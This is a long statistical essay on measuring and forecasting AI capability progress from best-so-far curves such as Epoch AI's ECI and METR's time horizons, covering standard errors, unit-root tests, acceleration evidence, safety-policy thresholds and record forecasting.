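If the series is trend-stationary and its deviations are independent, the standard error of the least-squares slope is s / √Σ(t(i) − t̄)², where s is the typical distance of the data points from the line. Here s is 1.0 points, so the standard error is 0.8 points a year.

If the series is a random walk with drift, the standard error of the mean change is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of changes. The changes have a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so the standard error is 0.45 points a quarter, or 1.8 points a year.

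These are the usual pairings of estimator and error model, but either estimator works under either model. The standard errors, in points a year, are then:

| | Independent deviations around a trend | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Mean change | 1.0 | 1.8 |

The choice of estimator hardly matters here, but least squares is a sensible default because it is noticeably more precise if there is a fixed trend and only about 4% less precise if there isn't. Using a spreadsheet's standard error of 0.8 is a serious mistake if the series is really a random walk.

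The margins differ because an unusually good quarter affects only one point around a fixed trend, but raises every later point in a random walk. A line may fit a random walk closely even though its slope reflects a few lucky quarters.

With so few data points, a 95% range extends about 2.6 standard errors either side of the estimate. The range is 11.6 to 15.5 points a year using least squares and assuming independent deviations, and 8.5 to 17.9 using the mean change and assuming a random walk. Only the first range excludes a true rate of 10 points a year.

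Waiting for more data helps much more if the deviations are independent than if the values follow a random walk. With independent deviations of this size, 15 months of quarterly values give a standard error just under 1 point a year, while a random walk with these changes would need about five years to reach the same precision.

In one intermediate case, where half of each deviation carries over to the next quarter, the least-squares standard error is about 25% larger than with independent deviations of the same size.

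### Why unit-root tests don't settle the matter

Statisticians have tests that are supposed to tell a trend-stationary series from one with a unit root. The best known is the Dickey–Fuller test. It starts from the equation

y(t) = λ + φ·y(t−1) + δ·t + ε(t),

where φ is the share of the previous value that carries over, λ and δ·t allow for drift and a trend, and ε(t) is the new surprise. Subtracting y(t−1) from both sides puts the change on the left and φ − 1 in front of y(t−1) on the right. The test assumes that φ is 1 and asks whether the data are hard to reconcile with that.

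The KPSS test, named after the four economists who proposed it, starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is trend-stationary, and is used to check whether the data contradict it. The analyst fits a trend line and keeps a running total of the deviations from it. The total stays small if the deviations die out quickly, because positive and negative ones soon cancel, but it can drift far from zero if they persist.

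The Dickey–Fuller regression on the seven quarterly scores gives a carry-over share of 0.36, with a test statistic of −1.8. The test doesn't reject a unit root at the usual 5% level, since that would require a statistic below about −3.4 even in a long series. The estimate of 0.36 isn't good evidence of a trend either, because fitting a trend to a short series makes the carry-over look much smaller than it is.

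The KPSS test rejects trend stationarity at the 5% level when its statistic exceeds 0.146. The statistic is 0.162 with no allowance for correlation between neighbouring quarters and 0.137 with an allowance for a lag of one quarter, so the result depends on the setting. Seven points are too few to tell which setting is right, and the threshold comes from theory that assumes a long series.

By a rough calculation, ten or twenty points wouldn't be enough. If the true carry-over share is 0.9, the standard error of its estimate is about 0.14 with ten points and 0.10 with 20. The true share is then at most about one standard error from 1, but the test requires the estimate to be more than three standard errors away. The test would need well over a hundred points to usually distinguish a share of 0.9 from 1, and around 30 for a share of 0.5.

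Economists struggle to tell whether a series has a unit root even when they have far more data. Cornwall, Chen and Sauley (2021), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning*, compared nine unit-root tests on simulated monthly series of roughly 60 to 600 values (5 to 50 years). Half of the series had a unit root, and the others had a carry-over share between 0.9 and 0.9999. Combining the tests with machine learning correctly identified 36 percentage points more of the second group than the best single test did. They also point out that different tests can disagree about the same series, and that the analyst's choice of equation affects the result. They cite a conventional rule for such situations, "When in doubt, assume a unit root", but don't think it is always appropriate.

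A running maximum causes problems for the Dickey–Fuller test even in a long series, because the test's standard equation doesn't describe that kind of data. In the simulations, as in the textbook version of the test, surprises are normally distributed with a constant spread, so they can be negative and are practically never exactly zero. Of the 18 changes in the month-end ECI curve in this period, seven were zero and none was negative. How much of an error carries over also depends on how high the record already is, so there is no single φ to estimate.

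The two tests can err in different directions for the same reason. The start-up effect leaves a bend in the curve, which KPSS may classify as a lasting deviation. Long plateaus have a similar effect because they keep the curve above or below its trend line for many periods in a row.

An analyst with enough data could replace the standard thresholds with ones derived from simulated running maxima, some from a steady trend and some from a random walk, each with as many attempts as the real curve. Testing the attempts themselves would be better still. Neither approach is likely to give a clear answer with seven quarters or 13 records.

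The practical solution is to publish the slope with both standard errors and state the assumption behind each. If there is room for only one, the random-walk figure is probably the better choice, because some improvements do carry over to later systems, and overstating the uncertainty usually does less harm than ruling out a rate that is still possible.

### How much the dates matter

A quarterly series doesn't have to use March, June, September and December. Moving the dates by a month or two gives these results, with standard errors in brackets:

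| Month-ends, three months apart | Least squares (fixed trend) | Mean change (random walk) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to June 2026 | 13.5 (0.8) | 13.2 (1.8) |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 13.9 (1.9) | 15.2 (4.2) |
| February 2025 to May 2026 | 14.4 (0.8) | 15.2 (2.0) |

The mean change varies by 2 points a year because its end points change. Both of the later series start with o1, which had by then held the record for over a month, and end with GPT-5.5 Pro, soon after a jump of more than 3 points. The least-squares estimate varies by less than 1 point a year.

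The standard errors are also unstable. In the series that starts in January, the changes range from 0.45 to 6.64 points, and the random-walk standard error is more than twice as large as in the first series. An estimate of spread from five or six changes is always rough, and 1.8 is the lowest of the three, so a careful analyst would treat it as a minimum.

Epoch AI's own rate of 14 points a year is well within all of these margins. It is slightly higher than the 13.5 from the quarter-end scores because Epoch AI's line starts with o1-mini in September 2024 and goes through the record holders instead of regular dates. Leaving out o1-mini lowers the slope through the records from 14.2 to 13.9, and switching to quarter-end scores lowers it to 13.5.

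The mean change is much more sensitive to that first model. The record rose by 14.9 points a year from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, compared with 13.4 when starting from o1. The start-up effect may explain part of the difference, which is a good reason to begin the calculation with o1.

### Errors in the scores themselves

The standard errors so far reflect how unevenly the published scores rise, but the scores themselves are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is 2.1 points. Dividing by a year and a half gives a standard error of 1.4 points a year for the rate of progress.

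Combining this with the random-walk standard error (by taking the square root of the sum of their squares) raises the standard error from 1.8 to 2.3. The combined figure includes some of the measurement error twice, because errors in the scores already make the quarterly changes look more variable.

However, the errors are probably not independent. Independent errors of the published size would alone give the quarterly changes a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.1, even including real differences between quarters. So the scores of successive record holders probably err in the same direction.

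One likely reason is that GPT-5 anchors the scale. The intervals tend to be wider for scores further from GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5.1, at 149.63, has an interval only 2.3 points wide. If the method overstates distances above GPT-5 by a tenth, it also overstates the later rate of progress by a tenth. The scores would still lie close to a line, so readers couldn't detect the error from their scatter.

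The record rose by 12.48 points in the ten months between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, or 14.9 points a year. If GPT-5's score is held fixed, the interval for Claude Fable 5's score gives a rate of between 11.1 and 18.8 points a year.

Epoch AI's 500 refits are better suited to related errors than a standard error from the scatter, because these errors can tilt the whole line in each refit. But every refit uses the same models and release dates, so the resulting interval describes how precisely Epoch can measure the progress that happened. If progress is a random walk, the interval doesn't account for how much more or less progress the same underlying drift could have produced by chance over that year and a half.

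### How METR fitted its trend

METR's time-horizon trend raises the same questions on a different scale. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 frontier and four near-frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. They ran each model about eight times on each of 170 tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. They then used least squares to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the model's announcement date.

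Developers had withdrawn the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so for those early points the researchers tested the closest models still available and used the original release dates. GPT-2 couldn't run in their harness, so they assumed it would fail every task except the very short ones.

The sample of frontier models includes Claude 3 Opus, which had a horizon of 6.4 minutes, even though the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had already reached 8.6 minutes. The sample is therefore not limited to record holders. It leaves out weak systems, but a model near the frontier can stay in even if it did slightly worse than an earlier one. A line fitted to this sample depends less on a single lucky score than a line fitted to records alone.

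On a logarithmic scale, a constant slope means a constant doubling time, equal to ln 2 divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240), which means that horizons grew by a factor of 3.4 a year (2.9 to 4.6). Horizons measured at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval with a three-level bootstrap. They drew families of similar tasks at random, then tasks within each family, then individual runs, and recalculated the trend for each of 10,000 samples. Each sample uses the same tasks for every model, so an unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's horizon and shifts the trend line down without changing its slope much. This is why they have more confidence in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

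Their bootstrap measures how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks. METR similarly describes its intervals as the range to expect from an entirely new set of tasks. The models stay the same in every draw, so the interval leaves out the chance that developers might have released better or worse ones. (A separate sensitivity analysis, which estimated when AI would reach a one-month horizon, did redraw the models.) The line explains at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. With 12 models, that implies a standard error of at most about 6.5% of the slope if deviations from the trend are independent. As with the ECI, the standard error would be larger if the deviations were permanent.

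Errors that affect old and new models differently matter more for the slope. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in regularization, a technique that pulls estimates away from extreme values, cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. Suppose horizons had doubled eight times in two years, or once every 91 days. If the correction lowered only the last horizon, by 20%, it would remove about a third of a doubling and raise the average doubling time to 95 days.

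Changing the tasks can also change the slope of the line. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different trends. One of the original paper's main researchers also wrote, in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026), that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

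*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR adds a model only when it expects the model to advance the frontier. Given this selection, it argues, the S-shaped curve METR uses to estimate horizons almost automatically produces a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

Selecting models by their expected performance could distort the slope if METR became stricter over time, because later points would be closer to the true frontier than earlier ones. A constant selection rule would mostly raise the whole line. This method also avoids the main problem with using record holders, because a lucky result can't help a model get into the sample.

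METR's choices seem less systematic than the criticism implies. METR prioritizes models whose autonomy might pose risks, sometimes tests others out of curiosity, and skips some because it lacks the capacity. In May 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon, although GPT-5.5 scored higher on the ECI than any model released before it.

The argument about the S-shaped curve seems weaker. METR uses that curve to convert a model's successes and failures into a task length, without using release dates. The curve can therefore affect how large each improvement looks, but not how many months separate one improvement from the next.

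## Judging whether progress has sped up or slowed

A best-so-far curve has flat stretches and sudden jumps even when AI improves at a constant rate, and readers can easily mistake these for slowdowns and speed-ups. The steep beginning caused by the start-up effect also makes the rest of the curve look slow. To judge whether the pace has changed, an analyst has to estimate how often a constant rate would produce the same pattern.

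### Flat stretches and jumps at a constant rate

In the Gumbel model with a drift of 0.1, each attempt has a 90.5% chance of falling short of the record, so the chance that twenty in a row fall short is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If that happens, the curve stays level even though the average system improves by 2 units over those attempts, about one and a half times the standard deviation of the scores.

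The 13.5% applies to twenty particular attempts, such as the next twenty. A longer series of attempts has more chances to include a plateau. Over 100 attempts, the probability of at least one flat stretch of twenty or more is about 80%, so a stretch picked out after it has happened is very weak evidence of a slowdown.

The ECI had a flat stretch of exactly this length in mid-2026. Epoch's September data include twenty models released after Claude Fable 5, none of which beat it. About 8% of models since GPT-4 have set a record. If each new model had that chance, twenty in a row would fail to set a record 19% of the time.

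Whether progress seems to have slowed depends heavily on which models count as attempts. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 54 models failed to set a record. If each had an 8% chance, a run of failures that long would happen only about 1% of the time. But most of them were small models with no realistic chance, and only four came within six points of GPT-4. Even if a serious contender had a one-in-three chance of setting a record, four misses in a row would happen 20% of the time. Using scores to decide which models were serious is circular, so an analyst should decide which models count before looking at the scores.

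Jumps are just as easy to overinterpret. In the quarterly ECI series, the largest gain (5.07 points) is 2.6 times the smallest (1.96), although a straight line fits the scores to within about a point. However, the three largest of the six gains all came in the last three quarters. If the gains were in random order, that would happen one time in 20, and the three largest would all come first or all come last one time in ten.

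This hint of a speed-up also depends on the dates. Here are the gains in the first and last six months of the three quarterly series from the previous section:

| Month-ends, three months apart | First six months | Last six months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to June 2026 | 4.84 | 7.41 | 1.5 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 4.84 | 11.42 | 2.4 |
| February 2025 to May 2026 | 7.33 | 8.65 | 1.2 |

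All three ratios are above 1, but an analyst could report anything from a slight speed-up to more than a doubling by moving the dates a month or two.

### Broken trends and unit roots

The usual way to describe a change of pace is as a broken trend, meaning a fixed trend whose level or slope changes at some date. Suppose a series runs 50, 52, 54, 56, 64, 66, 68, 70. A trend of 2 points per period that moved up by 6 points in period 5 could produce exactly these numbers, but so could a random walk with a drift of 2 points per period and a single surprise of 6 points in period 5.

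Smaller surprises fade if the series follows a trend with one break, but they last if it is a random walk. A standard unit-root test compares the series with a single straight line. A series with a break stays on one side of that line for long stretches, so the result wrongly suggests that all changes last, when only the break does.

More data doesn't solve this problem. *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that when a series fluctuates in a stationary way around a broken trend, standard tests can't reject a unit root even in an unlimited sample. Perron devised tests that allow for one break whether or not the series has a unit root, and applied them to American economic data. He allowed a change of level at the 1929 crash in one set of series and a change of slope after 1973 in postwar output. With those breaks, he rejected a unit root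 for most of the series.

Zivot and Andrews, in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the two break dates as known in advance, although they looked like good choices because economists had already seen output drop in 1929 and slow after 1973. Their version of the test estimates the date from the data and adjusts for having searched for it.

An analyst who tests every possible date for a change in the pace of progress and keeps the most striking result is selecting for luck. The best of many noisy scores is too high for the same reason. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance for ten dates is lower, but still well above 5%.

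Ho and colleagues tested how reliably accelerations can be detected in AI capability scores. They fit two connected lines to the scores of frontier models, estimate the break date from the data, and count an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. In simulations with moderate noise where the slope did double, the method detected the change within two or three months if all models accelerated. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data.

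If a real doubling and no change are equally likely beforehand, and the method catches every real doubling, an alarm raises the probability that one has occurred from 50% to only 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

On the real data, the method put the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the method's threshold.

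### The evidence for a speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests which kind of trend best predicts scores that weren't used to fit it. Epoch fitted eight kinds of trend to four measures of capability. They ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models.

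Epoch fitted each candidate curve to the data up to some date, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated the process. This guards against curves that fit the past closely only because they are flexible. Epoch reached the same broad conclusions when it repeated the analysis on four versions of the data, including record holders only, main releases from three large companies, and the best score on each day.

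Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch built from mathematics benchmarks. The pair of separate lines predicted these three best overall. It showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence for a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break.

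The fourth measure was an index of results on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that the benchmark may not measure what recent training has improved, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

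Epoch AI used the same split in September 2026 when it estimated 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and every later model as reasoning. The gap between the two rates exceeds a cautious margin of error. With quarter-end scores and the random-walk assumption, the rates are 13.2 and 5.7 points a year, with standard errors of 1.8 and 2.1, and the difference is about 2.7 times its standard error.

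Reasoning training may not be the whole explanation, though. The best non-reasoning score rose by 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by 11 points a year from then until GPT-4.5. Choosing that dividing date after seeing the scores probably exaggerates the contrast. But the date roughly matches the April 2024 break that Ho and colleagues found, which came five months before the first reasoning models. Epoch warns that several changes came close together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power when answering.

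METR's time horizons show a similar pattern when the trend starts later. The January 2026 estimates from METR are:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The three estimates overlap, since all of them include the models released since 2024. They predate METR's correction of March 2026, which slightly lowered the estimate of recent growth. The fit that starts in 2019 relies on the older set of tasks for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but the two later fits don't, so the change of tasks can't explain the difference between 131 and 89 days.

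The timing of the claim makes it more convincing. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. Later models could have returned to the old trend, but they didn't. A break proposed early and then supported by new data is much better evidence than one found by searching a finished series.

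### A real change or a change in the tests

The argument that progress really sped up is based on a known cause. Companies began training models to reason at length, and measured progress sped up at about the same time in mathematics and programming. The new methods should help most in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where answers are harder to check.

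Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that a change in the tests could produce the same bend. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and reasoning. If newer models take more of these tests than older ones did, the index gradually comes to measure something else.

Suppose AI's general knowledge improves by a steady 2 points a year and its reasoning by a steady 18. An index that gives knowledge three quarters of the weight and reasoning one quarter rises by 6 points a year. If the weights are reversed, it rises by 14. These numbers are deliberately extreme, but they show that a shift in weight from knowledge to reasoning could reproduce Epoch's two slopes without any acceleration in either ability.

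As evidence, Lewis points to the ECI's benchmark slopes, which determine how sharply scores rise with capability. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones. The statistical model should account for this difference, but only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, and real benchmarks fit that curve to varying degrees.

Lewis proposes a similar explanation for METR's horizons. The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single-step software actions, and most of the others have many steps. If a model has to complete ten steps in a row, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of finishing from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore produce faster gains once models reached the longer tasks, and Lewis finds that METR's raw scores began rising faster at roughly that point.

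If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons don't confirm each other, because both bend where the harder tests begin. The straight line for WeirdML also fits his account, since WeirdML uses one benchmark throughout. But he calls his case far from conclusive. Steeper benchmarks would also appear if the tests had changed and the statistical model had properly corrected for the change.

Testing old and new models on one fixed set of tasks, some easy enough for the old models and some hard enough for the new ones, would help show whether progress has sped up. An analyst could also refit METR's trend using only the longer tasks and check whether it still steepens in 2024. Until someone does this, a real speed-up in mathematics and programming seems more likely than not, because later data supported METR's early suggestion of one, but its size is much less certain.

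### How the vertical scale bends the trend

Any series that keeps rising can be drawn as a straight line by choosing the right vertical scale, so whether progress has sped up depends partly on whether equal distances on the chart represent equal improvements.

Time horizons show how much the choice of scale matters. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. In minutes, that increase is larger than all earlier gains combined. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, compared with about six from GPT-4's 4 minutes to Opus 4.5. Lewis doubts that any scale is the natural one. He thinks the available measures can rank systems, and perhaps roughly order the gaps between them, but can't show how large those gaps are.

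Judging the pace of progress on a logarithmic scale means treating every doubling of task length as equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI and comparing that with how long it takes people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 20.

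Frontier models crossed this range between 2023, with GPT-4, and early 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes. If true horizons rose rapidly during that period, the rise would be partly due to the choice of tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian accounted for the flat range, their estimates changed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new estimates predicted success on unseen tasks better than the standard method did.

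However, this doesn't remove the bend in METR's published trend. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's plot may show ability better than it shows task length, and a bend in it would also appear on the ability scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend itself.

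If two groups of systems climb from the same low score to the same high score, the group that takes less time is faster on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. Epoch's two groups allow almost no such comparison, because their ranges overlap by only about one point: the best non-reasoning score ended at 137.63 and the best reasoning score began at 136.64. Comparing 14 with 6 points a year therefore means assuming that a point near 150 represents about as much progress as a point near 130. If it represented less than half as much, the speed-up would disappear.

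### Safety thresholds based on the trend

Some AI companies' safety policies refer to the speed of progress, because AI that automates AI research could make capabilities grow faster than safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these policies. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI automation. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number.

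The first two are closer than they look. Two years of progress in one year is one year more than the trend. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months of progress in three, which is also a year more than the trend. Anterola and colleagues propose the five-times version as a common minimum. If C(n) is the capability score of a company's newest frontier model, t(n) is its release date and r₀ is the baseline rate, a model k releases earlier gives the rate

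r = (C(n) − C(n−k)) / (t(n) − t(n−k)).

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least 5r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart.

The minimum gap between release dates is essential because a small gain over a few days can produce a very high annual rate. On Epoch's scale, Claude Fable 5 scored 4.75 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released only 12 days earlier. That gives a rate of 144 points a year, more than nine times the baseline, which is Anthropic's rate from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measured from Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before Fable 5, the rate is 22 points a year, or 1.4 times the baseline.

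Anterola and colleagues calculated the rate of progress up to Claude Mythos Preview using Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which isn't comparable with Epoch's. Mythos scored 161, which was 16 points above Claude Opus 4.5 from 134 days earlier. That is 43.6 points a year, or 2.7 times the baseline of 16.4. This is well below a fivefold speedup but above the doubling in Anthropic's policy, which also requires that AI automation plausibly caused the speedup.

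The baseline in that example runs from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, so it includes the jump that came with reasoning. A baseline from an earlier period would probably be lower, which would make the threshold easier to cross. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period because a steady acceleration would raise a moving baseline every year and might never cross the threshold.

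For Epoch's ECI, the choice of baseline changes what a single quarter would have to show:

| Baseline | Points a year | One quarter at double the rate | One quarter at five times the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning trend | 6 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| Reasoning trend | 14 | 7.0 | 17.5 |
| Rise in the best score during 2024 | 16.5 | 8.2 | 20.6 |

The best score rose by 6.64 points between the end of January and the end of April 2026. That is about 4.4 times the non-reasoning trend, but less than double the reasoning trend.

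With the reasoning trend as the baseline, one quarter of data could be enough to detect a fivefold speed-up, but not to detect a doubling reliably. The usual quarterly gain is 3.5 points, and quarterly gains have had a standard deviation of between 1.1 and 2.3 points, depending on the months used. A fivefold rate would add 14 points to the usual gain, far more than chance could explain, while a doubling would add only 3.5. At the higher standard deviation, the gain would be 7 points or more in about 6% of quarters if the trend had not changed, and below 7 points in half of quarters if the rate had doubled. Over a full year, a doubling would add 14 points against a standard deviation of at most 4.7, so it should usually be detectable.

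Even if a best-so-far curve shows that progress has sped up, it can't show whether AI automation was the cause. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether the company also increased its computing power, and whether scores on tests of AI research rose unusually fast. They argue that faster progress might justify extra safeguards whatever the cause. For Anthropic, the margin of error on the speed-up since October 2025 is too wide to establish whether the rate of progress has doubled.

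## Forecasting the next records

To be useful, a forecast of a best-so-far curve has to be more accurate than a no-change forecast, which assumes the record will stay where it is. Over a few weeks, the no-change forecast is often exactly right because the curve is flat much of the time. Over longer periods, it is bound to be too low because the curve never falls, so its errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

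Month-end ECI scores from December 2024 to June 2026 show how fast the no-change forecast gets worse. Its rival in this table adds 1.10 points a month, the average rise over the same period:

| Months ahead | Average miss, no change | Average miss, adding 1.10 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The comparison favours the second forecast, which uses an average rise that nobody knew in advance. Even so, at one month it is hardly any better than the no-change forecast. Seven of the 18 months brought no new record, so the no-change forecast was exactly right in those months. At twelve months, beating the no-change forecast shows little more than that AI keeps improving.

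### When the next record comes and how large it is

A forecaster can predict the timing and size of records separately. Between o1 and June 2026, models set 11 more ECI records. These came 49 days apart on average and raised the best score by 1.8 points each.

If records arrive at random at this average rate, the chance of seeing none is 54% over 30 days and 16% over 90 days. Claude Fable 5's record lasted 86 days, until OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Under the same assumption, the chance of a wait at least that long is 17%.

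Random timing also makes the total gain over a year very uncertain. If future gains resemble the past 11, its standard deviation is 5.5 points, compared with about 2.2 when estimated from the quarterly scores. The two differ partly because the waits between records were quite regular. Their standard deviation was 24 days, about half of what random timing would produce, perhaps because companies release models on a schedule. But eleven waits are too few to rely on, and the clustering of records that Yin and Wang found in other data would widen the range.

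### Erdil and Sevilla's model of record sizes

Erdil and Sevilla modelled the size of each improvement on a machine-learning benchmark. If L(t) is the log-odds of the t-th record on benchmark c, their equation is

ln(L(t+1) − L(t)) = α_c + β·ln t + ε.

The term α_c allows some benchmarks to have larger improvements than others. Some benchmarks have too few records to estimate α_c well from their own data, so the model draws all the values from one normal distribution, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. β describes how improvements shrink as records accumulate, and ε is random noise.

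The fitted β was −0.573, so the typical improvement on the fourth record is 45% as large as on the first. With the average α_c of −1.545, if the fourth record on a benchmark is 60%, the median forecast for the fifth is 62.3%. The noise makes the range wide, with 95% of outcomes between 60.3% and 77%. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that improvements more than ten times the recent size are possible but happen at most about once in 50 records.

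Their data, from Papers with Code up to November 2021, had 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks. To test the model, they took the 254 benchmarks with at least four records, left out the last improvement on each, and predicted it from the rest:

| Forecast | Mean L² error (penalises large misses more) | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.0% | 16.9% |
| Improvements shrink exponentially | 17.3% | 10.8% |
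| Improvements shrink as a power of t | 16.9% | 10.6% |

Every case in this test was an improvement, so the no-change forecast could never be right. The result shows that the model can predict the size of a record once one occurs, but not whether one will occur in the next month or year.

Erdil and Sevilla tested both parts together on 1,731 video-game records in 25 categories. They fitted a trend to the gaps between records. If the gaps appeared to be shrinking, they drew at random from past gaps, because they didn't believe the gaps would keep shrinking exponentially. At eight weeks ahead, their combined forecast had an error of 3.17%, compared with 3.99% for a forecast of no change. This is a fairer test, but players trying to finish a game faster may not improve in the same way as AI systems.

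Epoch AI acknowledged in *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, its summary of the work, that the benchmark data couldn't establish a power law. The exponential version did almost as well, and the longest benchmark series had only 13 improvements. The work is best read as history, since it covers none of the models in Epoch's ECI curve and its source of benchmark results has closed.

Erdil and Sevilla also inferred from the slow shrinkage that benchmarks were far from saturation. That inference was about the average benchmark in 2021 and is a poor guide to newer ones, which tend to saturate within a few years. The log-odds scale also assumes that systems can approach 100%. If wrong labels cap scores at 92%, the model will keep forecasting gains above that.

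### What forecasters have tried since

More recent work has mostly extrapolated trends in a combined index instead of predicting individual records on many benchmarks. For instance, Epoch's comparison of eight trend shapes tested each on the following six months of scores. Over six months, a no-change forecast would have missed much of the rise, so the comparison is more useful for choosing a trend than for predicting next month's record.

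*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) compared the no-change forecast, there called persistence, with several methods from time-series statistics. The task was to forecast how well an existing model will do on newer questions, rather than the score of the next record holder.

Researchers tested 19 open-source models on 12 sets of dated material, including news, patents and medical papers, and grouped each model's results by the date of the material. A fixed model's accuracy can rise or fall as the material gets newer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna did worse on newer scientific citations but better on questions about more recent news.

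Persistence, which uses the latest score as the forecast, had an average error about a third lower than forecasting with the mean of all earlier scores a year ahead, and about a fifth lower a month ahead. In the monthly tests, persistence was less accurate than every time-series method, from simple smoothing to Chronos-2, a model trained to forecast many kinds of series. A single month's score is noisy, so a method that also uses earlier months has an advantage.

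Persistence ignores the upward drift of a best-so-far curve, so these results don't show that it forecasts such a curve well. They do matter for benchmarks that keep adding new questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that does this, Thomas and colleagues found that the error in predicting next month's accuracy more than doubled when the latest available result was 12 months old instead of one. The record holder's score could therefore change before a better model arrives. A forecaster needs to specify whether the future record will count old scores on old questions or require a retest.

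### Why forecast errors widen

Other technologies have much longer histories than AI benchmarks. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected annual costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that clearly improved, including transistors and polystyrene. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so a forecast starts at the latest value and adds the average past change for each future year.

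Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. New surprises accumulate, and the estimated drift may differ from the true one. For a forecast h periods ahead,

error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next h surprises.

Let K be the standard deviation of the surprises and m the number of past changes used to estimate the drift. The surprises contribute a variance of h × K². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying an error by h multiplies its variance by h², so the total is

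K² × (h + h²/m).

The square root of this gives the typical error. Here it is for a short and a longer history, as a multiple of K:

| Periods ahead | 5 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

The length of the history hardly matters for a forecast one period ahead. The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon, h, equals the length of the history. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift dominates, and the error grows almost in proportion to h rather than to its square root.

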